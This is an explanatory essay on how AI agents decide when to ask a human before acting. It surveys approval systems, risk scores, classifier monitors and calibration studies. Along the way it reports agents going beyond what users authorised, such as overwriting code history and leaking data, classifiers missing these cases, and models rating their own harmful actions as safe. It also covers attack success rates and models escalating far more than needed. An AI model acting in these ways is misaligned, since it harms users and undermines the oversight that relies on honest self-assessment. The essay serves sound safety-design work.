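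OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, escalates when an action would cross a boundary, rather than when its confidence falls below a limit. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs by default in a sandbox, a restricted environment without network access where it can typically change only the current project. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists requests that each need approval on their own, including commands that need wider permissions, blocked network connections, edits outside the permitted folders and visits to new websites. ChatGPT also has simple gates for connected apps. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes one setting that always asks, one that asks only before making changes, and one that approves low-risk actions automatically.

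Rules that check each action separately can miss a dangerous sequence. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, gives the example of an agent that reads confidential material and later sends data outside the company. Each action might be allowed alone, but a rule that tracks the session could forbid the second after the first. Tallam's solution checks for specific combinations of actions rather than adding up points.

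### Adding up risk factors

Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, describe a scoring rule in business software for managing work orders across shops. Each of the 85 tools that an agent can use has a starting risk level of low (0), medium (1), high (2) or critical (3). The circumstances of each request then move the level up or down:

| Factor | Change in level |
|---|---|
| Affects more than 10 records | +1 |
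| Handles more than 5 items in a batch | +1 |
| Involves a different brand | +1 |
| Overwrites published content | +1 |
| Has no way to undo it | +1 |
| Affects exactly one record | −1 |
| Stays within the user's own shop | −1 |

A person must approve the action if the score is 2 or more. A low-risk tool therefore needs approval if its action is irreversible and involves another brand, though neither factor would be enough alone. The software also has a hard gate that blocks any action on another customer company's data, whatever the score.

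The points have some of the weaknesses of clinical scores. A batch of 20 records earns two points for a single fact, its size. Pan and Hou describe creating 50 tickets at once with a low-risk tool as medium risk, but under their table it seems to be high risk.

Unlike NEWS2, the rule also subtracts points for reassuring facts. If a high-risk tool (2) takes an irreversible action (+1) on one record (−1) in the user's own shop (−1), the score is 1, and the action needs no approval based on the score alone. Pan and Hou separately mark 20 of the tools as requiring approval, which may catch such cases.

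By the paper's own count, 23 of 1,247 requests to change data over four weeks (1.8%) led to an unnecessary escalation. The paper also reports an average escalation rate of 18.3%. If that rate applies to the same requests, about 228 were escalated, one in ten of them unnecessarily. The paper doesn't report how many risky actions the score let through, so readers can't calculate its sensitivity. In a separate test on 50 tasks, agents needed human help with 6% of tasks using the new tools and 22% using conventional ones, but the two sets of tools differed in too many ways to attribute the gap to the risk score.

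Doubts can also combine by multiplication. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) considers an agent that acts on speech and must correctly judge whether someone was addressing it, who was speaking, and what they said. If it is 95% sure of each, it is right about all three only 86% of the time (0.95³). A rule that escalates when any one of these confidence levels falls below 90% would still let the agent act.

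Whether 86% is enough depends on the stakes. Suppose a correct action scores 1, a mistake scores −C, and a clarifying question subtracts 0.3 but always leads to the correct action. Acting without asking scores 0.86 − 0.14C on average and asking first scores 0.7, so the agent should act without asking only if C is less than about 1.1. This is a calculation, not a test of a working agent, and it requires accurate confidence figures, which models often lack.

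### Hybrids in research and in coding agents

*LoMASA* (2026) describes a sales assistant for quotes to business customers that applies hard rules first. If a quote meets any of them, the decision goes to a manager, whatever the language models' output. Otherwise, a fast model makes the decision if its confidence reaches a threshold. If it doesn't, the quote goes to a slower model that reasons at more length and has its own threshold. A salesperson decides the quotes on which neither model is confident enough. The designers set each threshold to the lowest value at which no more than 10% of the decisions it accepted in validation data were wrong.

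Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, divide controls into "hard" and "soft". Hard controls always send certain actions to a person, such as a payment above a set limit or a command that rewrites a code project's history. Trading in a volatile stock falls under a soft control, which only raises a flag that a language model may weigh with the context. The framework has no weights or threshold for combining several flags, and Cheng and colleagues say they have not yet tested it empirically.

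The largest coding agents now use hybrids that combine fixed rules with a second model's judgment. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit the current project without a check. A separate classifier model compares most other actions with more than twenty block rules, such as those against mass deletion or disabling logs, then looks for exceptions and for evidence that the user authorized the action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Users can also require human approval before the agent uploads code changes or proposes them for merging.

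Codex has a similar reviewer for requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorization. Authorization can therefore offset risk, whereas under a simple any-one rule a serious risk always triggers a question to the user.

In both products, the agent responds to a blocked action by first looking for a safer way to continue, so a block doesn't automatically bring in a person. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and Codex stops its current turn after three denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. These limits combine evidence over time, as a count of abnormal vital signs combines evidence across a patient's body. But they count only blocked actions, so a long series of actions that the reviewer only just allowed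 adds nothing to the count.

### How well the companies' rules work

The published results come from the companies themselves. Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

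Dangerous actions are rare, so most blocks are probably false alarms, as in hospitals. If 10 actions in 10,000 were dangerous, the classifier would catch about eight of them and block about 40 harmless ones. A false alarm usually does little harm here, because the agent only has to find another way to do the task.

In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change did not clearly authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. Apparent consent had outweighed a serious warning sign, which can happen under any rule that lets factors offset each other.

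*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The auto-reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After these denials, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. The auto-reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

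People are often poor at checking these approval requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of them. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

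The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Even so, the decline within sessions suggests that each unnecessary question makes people less likely to notice the one that matters. An any-one rule with many conditions could therefore flag more dangerous actions and still result in fewer being caught. The study did not test this directly, because it compared people with a classifier.

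### When language models decide for themselves

Without a fixed rule, a language model has to judge for itself when to ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, studied how models make this choice. In their cost model, asking always costs the principal an amount c for time and effort. Acting costs nothing if the agent is right and a larger amount w if it is wrong. If p is the chance that the agent is right, acting costs (1 − p) × w on average, so the agent should ask when

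p < 1 − c/w.

If a mistake is four times as bad as asking a question, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right. If a mistake is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 95%. The rule combines two risk factors by multiplying the chance of a mistake by its severity. A fixed confidence limit of 80% would make the agent ask too often in the first case and too rarely in the second.

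The threshold works only if the agent's confidence is accurate. An agent that overestimates its accuracy by 10 percentage points will act at a true accuracy of 65% when it should wait for 75%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a larger constant error of this kind, in either direction, raises the expected cost.

One study tested eight language models on records of real human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. A fifth dataset, on whom a self-driving car should save in a crash, was a secondary check. The six models tested on it escalated at least 68% of its dilemmas.

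In each trial, the model made a prediction and then had to choose between acting on it and passing the decision to a person. The prompt usually included a statistic that showed how accurate such a prediction would be, such as that 91% of loan applicants with a credit score above 700 got approval. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju could then estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time:

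| Model | Accuracy at which it escalated half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% |

A figure above 100% comes from extending a fitted line, and means the model would escalate more than half its decisions even if it were always right. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts did not mention costs, but two agents with identical instructions could behave very differently. Model size did not explain the differences, since the larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini escalated less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

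The researchers removed the statistic and compared the new escalation rates with the old ones to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low on some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high on some comments.

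The researchers then tried to correct two of the models. The table shows how often each made the better choice when a mistake cost four times as much as asking:

| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Prompt states the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning before answering | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of taking the accuracy from the prompt, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and comparing the result with the cost of asking. The trained model made almost no mistakes at cost ratios from 2 to 50, even on the film data, which it had not been trained on.

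But the prompt still supplied the model's accuracy. When the prompt left it out, the model invented a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and made the right choice about 84% of the time overall. At a cost ratio of 4, where the exact figure matters more, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had taught the model to apply the formula but not to judge its own accuracy. A deployed agent rarely gets a reliable accuracy figure, and it often faces more than two options and uncertain costs.

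### Adding up evidence over many steps

An agent can also gather evidence about its own chance of success as it works. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) proposes a rule that adds up this evidence, and compares that rule in simulation with one that triggers on a single extreme signal. In this system a small model hands the task to a stronger model instead of a person, but the choice between rules is similar.

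The agent starts with an estimate of its chance of success. At each step it observes a signal, such as how uncertain the model is about its next word, and updates the estimate:

new log-odds of success = old log-odds + log-likelihood ratio of the signal.

The same addition justifies clinical scores, but here it combines successive readings of one signal instead of different vital signs. The agent escalates when the estimate falls below a threshold. Designers have to learn the likelihood ratios from past tasks with known results, because a model can be wrong even when its uncertainty is low.

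In the main simulation, signals range from 0 to 1, and a signal of x multiplies the odds of success by ((1 − x)/x)². The chance of success starts at 60%. Three signals of 0.6 in a row reduce it to about 12%, but an any-one rule with a limit of 0.85 would not escalate. The same rule would escalate after three reassuring signals of 0.3 followed by one of 0.9, even though the chance of success would still be about 75%.

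A wrong answer costs 1, a handover 0.15 and each of up to 40 steps 0.002, and the stronger model is right 90% of the time. At the last step, handing over costs 0.15 plus a 10% chance of error, or 0.25 in all, so the agent should escalate if its chance of success is below 75%. Earlier, it pays to wait for more evidence, and the best threshold is only 2% to 8%. Shaikh ran 40,000 simulated tasks:

| Rule | Correct answers | Running cost per task |
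|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 60.1% | 0.080 |
| Always escalate | 90.1% | 0.150 |
| Escalate on one extreme signal | 91.0% | 0.114 |
| Accumulated estimate, one fixed threshold | 95.8% | 0.111 |
| Accumulated estimate, best threshold at each step | 96.0% | 0.111 |

The five-point gap between the any-one rule and the accumulated estimate depends heavily on the budget. Shaikh acknowledges that with a limit of 0.85, the any-one rule reached 95.6% at a cost of 0.118. When each rule used its best setting, the total cost, including errors, was 0.151 for the accumulated estimate and 0.161 for the any-one rule, a difference of about 6%. The difference shrank to about 5% when successive signals were correlated but the update still treated them as independent.

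The simulation favors accumulation, because every signal tends to be somewhat worse in a failing task than in a successful one. A single limit should do better on tasks that look normal until one step goes badly wrong, but Shaikh did not test these.

Neither rule helps much if the signals are misleading. Shaikh gave some failing tasks the same signals as successful ones. When 30% of failures looked like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the agent escalated 37% of tasks instead of 47%.

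Shaikh also tested the idea on 257 real programming tasks, with a small model that solved 62.3% of them and a larger one that solved 80.9%. The agent predicted success using running averages of three measures of the small model's uncertainty. The AUROC of these predictions rose from 0.51 near the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end. The momentary signal was less reliable and barely separated successes from failures for part of the middle of the answer.

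The agent handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through the small model's answer, and solved 74.7% overall. A rule that decided only after the answer was complete needed about 40% more generated text to reach 75%. That measure counts words from both models equally, even though the larger model's words cost more to generate, so it understates the cost of handing over. The tests on real tasks also did not include a rule triggered by one extreme signal, so they measured the benefit of escalating early but did not compare a single limit with a sum.

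## Applying the comparison to an agent that weighs several risks

The studies of agents do not settle whether single limits or a combined score works better for deciding when to ask. A designer can make more progress by comparing the harm a mistake would cause with the burden of asking a question.

### From expected loss to a score

Let p be the chance that an action causes harm, L the size of that harm in dollars, and c the cost of stopping to ask. Acting without asking loses p × L on average. If a question always prevents the harm, asking costs c. The agent should therefore ask when

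p × L > c.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derived the same rule in terms of the chance that the agent is right. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p + log L > log c.

The first term splits further. A small p is nearly equal to the odds of harm, and each independent warning sign multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio. With a base chance p₀ and ratios r₁ to rₖ, the agent should ask when

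log p₀ + log r₁ + … + log rₖ + log L > log c.

Each term can be converted to points. Clinical scores have the same form but no separate term for L, the size of the harm, because the outcomes they predict are all very serious. An agent's mistakes range from a misnamed file to a ruined company, so its score needs points for L too.

Suppose that a question costs $5 and that a routine action has a 0.1% chance of causing $1,000 of harm. Suppose also that each warning sign doubles the odds of harm:

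| Situation | Chance of harm | Size of harm | Expected loss | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine action | 0.1% | $1,000 | $1 | no |
| One warning sign | 0.2% | $1,000 | $2 | no |
| Three independent signs | 0.8% | $1,000 | $8 | yes |
| Five independent signs | 3.1% | $1,000 | $31 | yes |
| Five signs that reflect one fact | 0.2% | $1,000 | $2 | no |
| Very unlikely but very large harm | 0.001% | $1,000,000 | $10 | yes |

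Five doublings multiply the odds by 32, from 1:999 to 32:999, which is a probability of about 3.1%. The signs together justify asking a question, though no single one would.

The fifth row shows the effect of double counting. An agent about to pay a new supplier might notice an unfamiliar name, an unfamiliar bank account, an unfamiliar address, no past invoices and no entry in the contact list. All five follow from the supplier being new. A score that counts them separately puts the expected loss at $31 when it is really $2, so the agent spends $5 on a question that isn't worth asking.

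In the last row, the chance of harm is a hundred times lower than for a routine action, but the harm is large enough on its own to justify asking. Separate limits, like those in Roitman's formula, can catch this case but miss others. For example, with limits of 5% for the chance of harm and $10,000 for its size, the agent would ask only in the last row.

The calculation assumes that the person who answers will spot the problem. Shaikh's threshold allows for mistakes by the stronger model that takes over, and a person's mistakes matter in the same way. If the person catches only a share r of harmful actions, the agent should ask when r × p × L > c. If the person catches 90%, the break-even expected loss rises from $5 to about $5.60. At 13.6%, the rate for testers in Anthropic's study, it rises to about $37, so even five independent signs would not justify a question.

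The downside of asking also varies. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person, who can answer one question at a time. A question that one agent could have resolved alone may delay another agent that needs the person. They prove that no policy that considers each task separately is always optimal. In simulations, a policy that estimated how pairs of tasks delay each other reduced losses by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

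The agents can also search for missing information before asking. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the records, and that each search would find it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 25% chance of succeeding. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that also fails, the third has a 10% chance, so asking becomes more attractive after each failure.

### A points table with hard gates

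A designer can turn the expected-loss rule into a table by letting each point stand for a doubling of expected loss. If an action with 0 points has an expected loss of $1, then 2 points mean $4 and 3 points mean $8. With questions at $5 each, the agent should ask at a total of 3. The cutoffs here are invented:

| Factor | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | Hard gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money at stake | up to $1,000 | $1,001–2,000 | $2,001–5,000 | above $5,000 |
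| Reversibility | easy to undo | takes some work to undo | takes days to undo | destroys the only copy, or sends private data outside |
| Other people affected | none | 1–10 | 11–100 | more than 100 |
| Clarity of the instruction | the principal named the action | the action follows from the task | the agent is guessing | the principal has forbidden it |
| Novelty | the agent has done it many times | a few times | never | none |

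The first three factors mostly affect the size of the harm, and the last two mostly affect its probability. The money gate is based on expected loss. A 0.1% chance of losing more than $5,000 is an expected loss of more than $5, which exceeds the cost of asking a question. The other gates cover harms that are hard to put a dollar value on.

Published frameworks offer starting points for the cutoffs. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) also measures money on a logarithmic scale. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) gives default irreversibility values of 0 for reading or searching, 0.10 for editing a file with a saved history, 0.70 for deleting data that can be restored, and 0.80 for sending an external message. If a designer treats these values as multipliers, the message carries eight times the risk of the file edit, or 3 points more.

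Three invented actions show how the rules differ:

- **Action A.** The principal says to sort out next week's deliveries. The agent plans to move eight customers to new dates at a cost of $1,500, which would take some phone calls to reverse. It has done this a few times.
- **Action B.** The principal clearly asks the agent to delete an old project archive. The agent has often deleted archives, but this one has no backup.
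- **Action C.** The agent plans to convert a copy of a report to another format with a tool it has never used. Everything else is routine.

For the pure sum, a reading past a gate earns the maximum of 2 points.

| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversibility | 1 | 2 (past the gate) | 0 |
| People | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clarity | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Novelty | 1 | 0 | 2 |
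| **Total** | **5** | **2** | **2** |
| Any-one rule (2 points or a gate on any factor) | act | ask | ask |
| Sum (total of 3 or more) | ask | act | act |
| Hybrid (total of 3 or more, or any gate) | ask | ask | act |

Action A has an expected loss of about $32, but the any-one rule misses it because every factor is moderate. The sum misses action B because the action involves no payment and so gets 0 points for money, yet rebuilding the archive might cost $20,000. Even a 0.1% chance that the agent has picked the wrong archive would make the expected loss $20. For action C, the any-one rule makes the agent ask a question that costs $5, when the expected loss is $4.

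If a designer dropped the 2-point limits and used only the gates, the agent would go ahead with action C, but also with action A. The hybrid's gates start beyond the top of the points scale because limits at the top of the scale, like the red score's, produce many alerts for little gain. These invented cases show how the rules differ, but not how often an agent would meet each kind of case.

### How far the hospital evidence carries over

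False alarm rates are calculated the same way for patients and agents, but the measured advantage of scores over single limits is much harder to transfer to agents.

Hospitals could test their rules on millions of sets of observations because they knew what happened to each patient within a day. Agents produce plenty of logs, but these rarely show whether an action caused harm. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to rate 998,481 actions by customers' agents from 1 to 10 for risk. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. The model rated each action in isolation, and Anthropic could not tell whether some of them, such as financial trades, had happened. Because the ratings were not linked to outcomes, they cannot be used to calculate a rule's sensitivity.

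Agents also change faster than patients do. A breathing rate of 25 means much the same today as it did in 2012, but a new model may make different mistakes from the last one under the same conditions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises operators to recalibrate after material changes to the agents, their tools, the scoring rubric or the workload.

Another difference is that a patient's abnormal vital signs tend to occur together because they come from the same failing body, while an agent's risk factors have no such common cause. For example, a clear instruction to do a familiar task can still involve deleting the only copy of something. If the factors are closer to independent, adding their points involves less double counting. But a single extreme factor with nothing else wrong should also be more common than on a ward, so gates may be more useful for agents than red scores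 are for patients. This is an inference from how the rules work and needs testing on real actions.

An aggregate score can also hide a serious risk when the other factors score low. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) rates add-on skills for agents from 0 to 3 on five dimensions and combines the ratings into a score out of 10, where anything up to 3.9 counts as benign. A skill with the maximum for irreversibility and 0 for everything else scores about 1.7. If it also has the maximum for how widely damage could spread, it scores 3.9 and still counts as benign. The formula is meant to find malicious skills, and irreversibility alone is no sign of malice, but the same weights would be a poor guide to when an agent should ask.

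*POLAR* (2026) takes the opposite approach and gives a sequence of actions the score of its weakest step. One irreversible step therefore reduces the sequence's score to zero, however safe the rest are. *AURA* (2025) keeps a weighted sum but adds a measure of whether the risk is spread out or concentrated in one or two places. A designer could use high concentration as a second trigger, which would make the rule a hybrid.

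A sum can also give too much weight to harmless items. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a simple formula that adds 0.5 for each tool that only reads internal data and 5 for each tool that can do something irreversible, such as a wire transfer. Eleven read-only tools would count for more than a wire-transfer tool. The paper replaces the formula with one that limits how much the number of tools can contribute.

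### Who should rate the risk

Nurses on a ward measure the patient, but an agent may have to rate its own actions, and it tends to rate them too favourably. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (*Self-Attribution Bias*, 2026) had language models rate actions either in a fresh conversation or right after producing them. In a fresh conversation, ratings separated working code from faulty code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.89 when the model rated its code in the same response that contained it.

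The errors were sometimes much larger. In one setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the project. In a simulation with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action.

Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect by itself. The bias came mainly from the code appearing in the conversation as the model's own earlier output. A designer can therefore reduce the bias by having a separate model, or the same model in a fresh conversation, do the rating.

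Ordinary software can supply most of the readings in the points table. It can look up the amount of a payment, count the recipients of a message, check for a backup, and search the log for similar actions. The clarity of the instruction is the main factor that needs a model's judgment. Using software for the rest matters because an agent that underestimates the odds of harm by a factor of eight scores the action 3 points too low, which is enough to reduce a clear case for asking to a total of 0.

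A risk rating can also go out of date during a task. *AURA-Eval* (2026) tests agents both when a danger first becomes visible and just before the risky action. In its example, an agent has to switch off household devices. The first test checks whether it recognizes that some are unsafe to switch off, and the second checks whether it acts on this by leaving the refrigerator and security camera on. A designer should therefore have the risk rated again just before each consequential action.

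### Adding up small risks over a long task

An action with an expected loss of $1 doesn't justify asking a person a question that costs $5. But 20 such actions have a combined expected loss of about $20, and one question about the whole plan may cost only $5. The agent should therefore keep a running total of the expected loss since a person last checked its work. Ideally, it asks before the total passes $5, because a later review helps only if someone can still undo the mistakes.

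Points can be added within one action because risk factors multiply, so their logarithms add. Expected losses from separate actions add directly, so the software must convert points back into dollars before adding them to the running total. For example, two actions with 2 points each have a combined expected loss of $8, which is worth 3 points, not 4. Ten actions with 0 points each have a combined expected loss of $10, although their points add up to 0.

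Hard gates need running totals too. A $5,000 gate on individual payments would catch one payment of $6,000 but not three of $2,000. A gate on total spending within a task would catch both.

In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) built a system with one risk budget for an entire task. Before each step, the system samples several possible results and estimates how bad each would be. It then calculates an average that gives the worst results the most weight, and checks whether this fits within the remaining budget. Risky early steps leave less of the budget for later ones.

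The extra weight on bad results corrects a weakness of plain expected loss. A 10% chance of losing $10 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1,000,000 both have an expected loss of $1, but a principal should not treat them as equal if the larger loss would mean bankruptcy.

In tests with the Llama3-70B model, Pan and colleagues' system cut the success rate of direct attacks on the agent from 87.75% to 43.5%, and that of indirect attacks from 45.5% to 13.95%. It did not reduce performance on tasks without an attack. These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the shared budget.

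A running total can also include signs that the task is going badly. *TACIT-Switch* (2026) adds up signals such as repeated or invalid actions, uncertainty and stalled progress, and hands the task to a stronger model when the cumulative risk passes a learned threshold.

Checking every step separately can also lead to too many questions. If an agent asks about 5% of its steps and the steps are independent, it has a 36% chance of finishing a 20-step task without asking anything (0.95²⁰). *The Stochastic Gap* therefore measures both the share of steps and the share of whole cases that an agent can handle alone.

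### When each design works best

Single limits work best for a few severe dangers that software can recognize reliably. They need no outcome data, suit harms that nobody can quantify, and are easy to explain and audit. If the limit is $5,000, a principal can search the log for larger payments made without approval. An aggregate score of 4 is harder to check, because the auditor has to verify every reading and weight behind it.

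People already think about some permissions this way. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 61.7% of survey respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 56.1% ruled out full administrator access, and 23.4% ruled out deletion. A designer could make each of these permissions a hard gate for the users who rule it out.

A sum works best when most mistakes are moderate, several roughly independent factors affect the risk, and the agent acts often enough to provide data for setting the weights. The same practitioners judged many requests by their context. 67.3% were less likely to approve a request that did not fit the task, and 82.2% were more likely to approve one in a controlled or isolated environment. A sum can combine such considerations, while separate limits would either miss risky combinations or make the agent ask many questions.

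A hybrid suits an agent that faces both severe single dangers and combinations of moderate ones, such as an assistant that handles payments, files and messages. The hybrid takes more work to maintain because the designer has to set both the gates and the weights.

### Calibrating a rule from reviewed logs

A designer who wants to replace invented cutoffs with measured ones first needs to log every factor separately, because the total alone can't show which weights are wrong.

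People should then review a sample that includes actions the agent took without asking. Reviewing only the flagged actions would repeat the mistake of the hospital studies that included only patients for whom staff had already called a team. One option is to review every action past a gate, one in ten of the others with at least 2 points, and one in a hundred of the rest. The analysis would then count each reviewed action 1, 10 or 100 times to restore the original proportions. The sample should also include whole tasks because, as *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) explains, steps within a task depend on each other and a good final answer can hide an earlier failure.

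Past approvals are poor evidence of what is safe. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time, and the study notes that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines. The model in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) predicted users' permission choices with 94.4% accuracy when its confidence was high, but even a perfect predictor would reproduce users' careless choices.

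Reviewers should therefore judge each action afresh, with time to look at its consequences. When Anthropic had a model regrade Claude Code sessions, the model rated the severity of harm from 0 to 10 and, separately, how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Separate ratings let a designer distinguish an agent's mistake from a harmful action that the user wanted.

Reviewers will sometimes disagree. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model label 125 agent actions in the roles of three reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one 45. Real people might agree more or less than that, but the gap is a reason to have several people label the same actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends planting known dangerous actions among the requests and measuring how many of them reviewers catch. The result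 is an estimate of r in the expected-loss rule.

With enough labels, the designer can fit the weights by logistic regression, then try each possible threshold and add up the penalties for its mistakes. Turan set a penalty of 1 for asking a needless question or asking about an action that should never happen, 5 for going ahead with an action that needed approval, and 50 for going ahead with one that should never happen. On the 125 actions, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to ask about almost everything.

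That result depends heavily on the sample, because Turan chose hard cases and two-thirds of them were unsafe. Suppose a real log has 1,000 actions, of which 990 are safe, 6 need approval and 4 should never happen. With the same penalties, asking about everything gives a total penalty of 994, while never asking gives 230. A designer who calibrates an agent on hard cases could therefore make it ask far too often.

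A threshold that fits the reviewed sample may do worse on new actions. To guard against this, *READY or Not* (2026) chooses the threshold on one set of data, using a target 5 percentage points stricter than necessary, then tests it unchanged on data not used to choose it.

Calibration can take thousands of reviews. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, studied when to release AI answers to financial questions without human review. They wanted 90% confidence that no more than 5% of the released answers were wrong, and used checked benchmark answers in place of expert reviews. Their method approved a release rule in only 3 of 30 runs with 1,000 reviews, but in 29 of 30 with 5,000. The approved rule released a quarter of the answers, and 1.2% of those released were wrong.

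The number of reviews needed grows with the inverse square of the safety margin, which is the gap between the true error rate and the permitted one. In Cho and Sun's simulations, a margin of 5 percentage points required 600 reviews and a margin of 1 point required 16,300. They also prove that no other method can avoid this growth.

Rare harms are harder still, because a designer needs about 3,000 randomly chosen actions with no harm among them to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of actions cause harm. For a limit of 0.001%, like the chance in the million-dollar example, they need about 300,000. Few organizations could review that many actions, so designers will have to set the gates for the rarest and worst harms by judgment.
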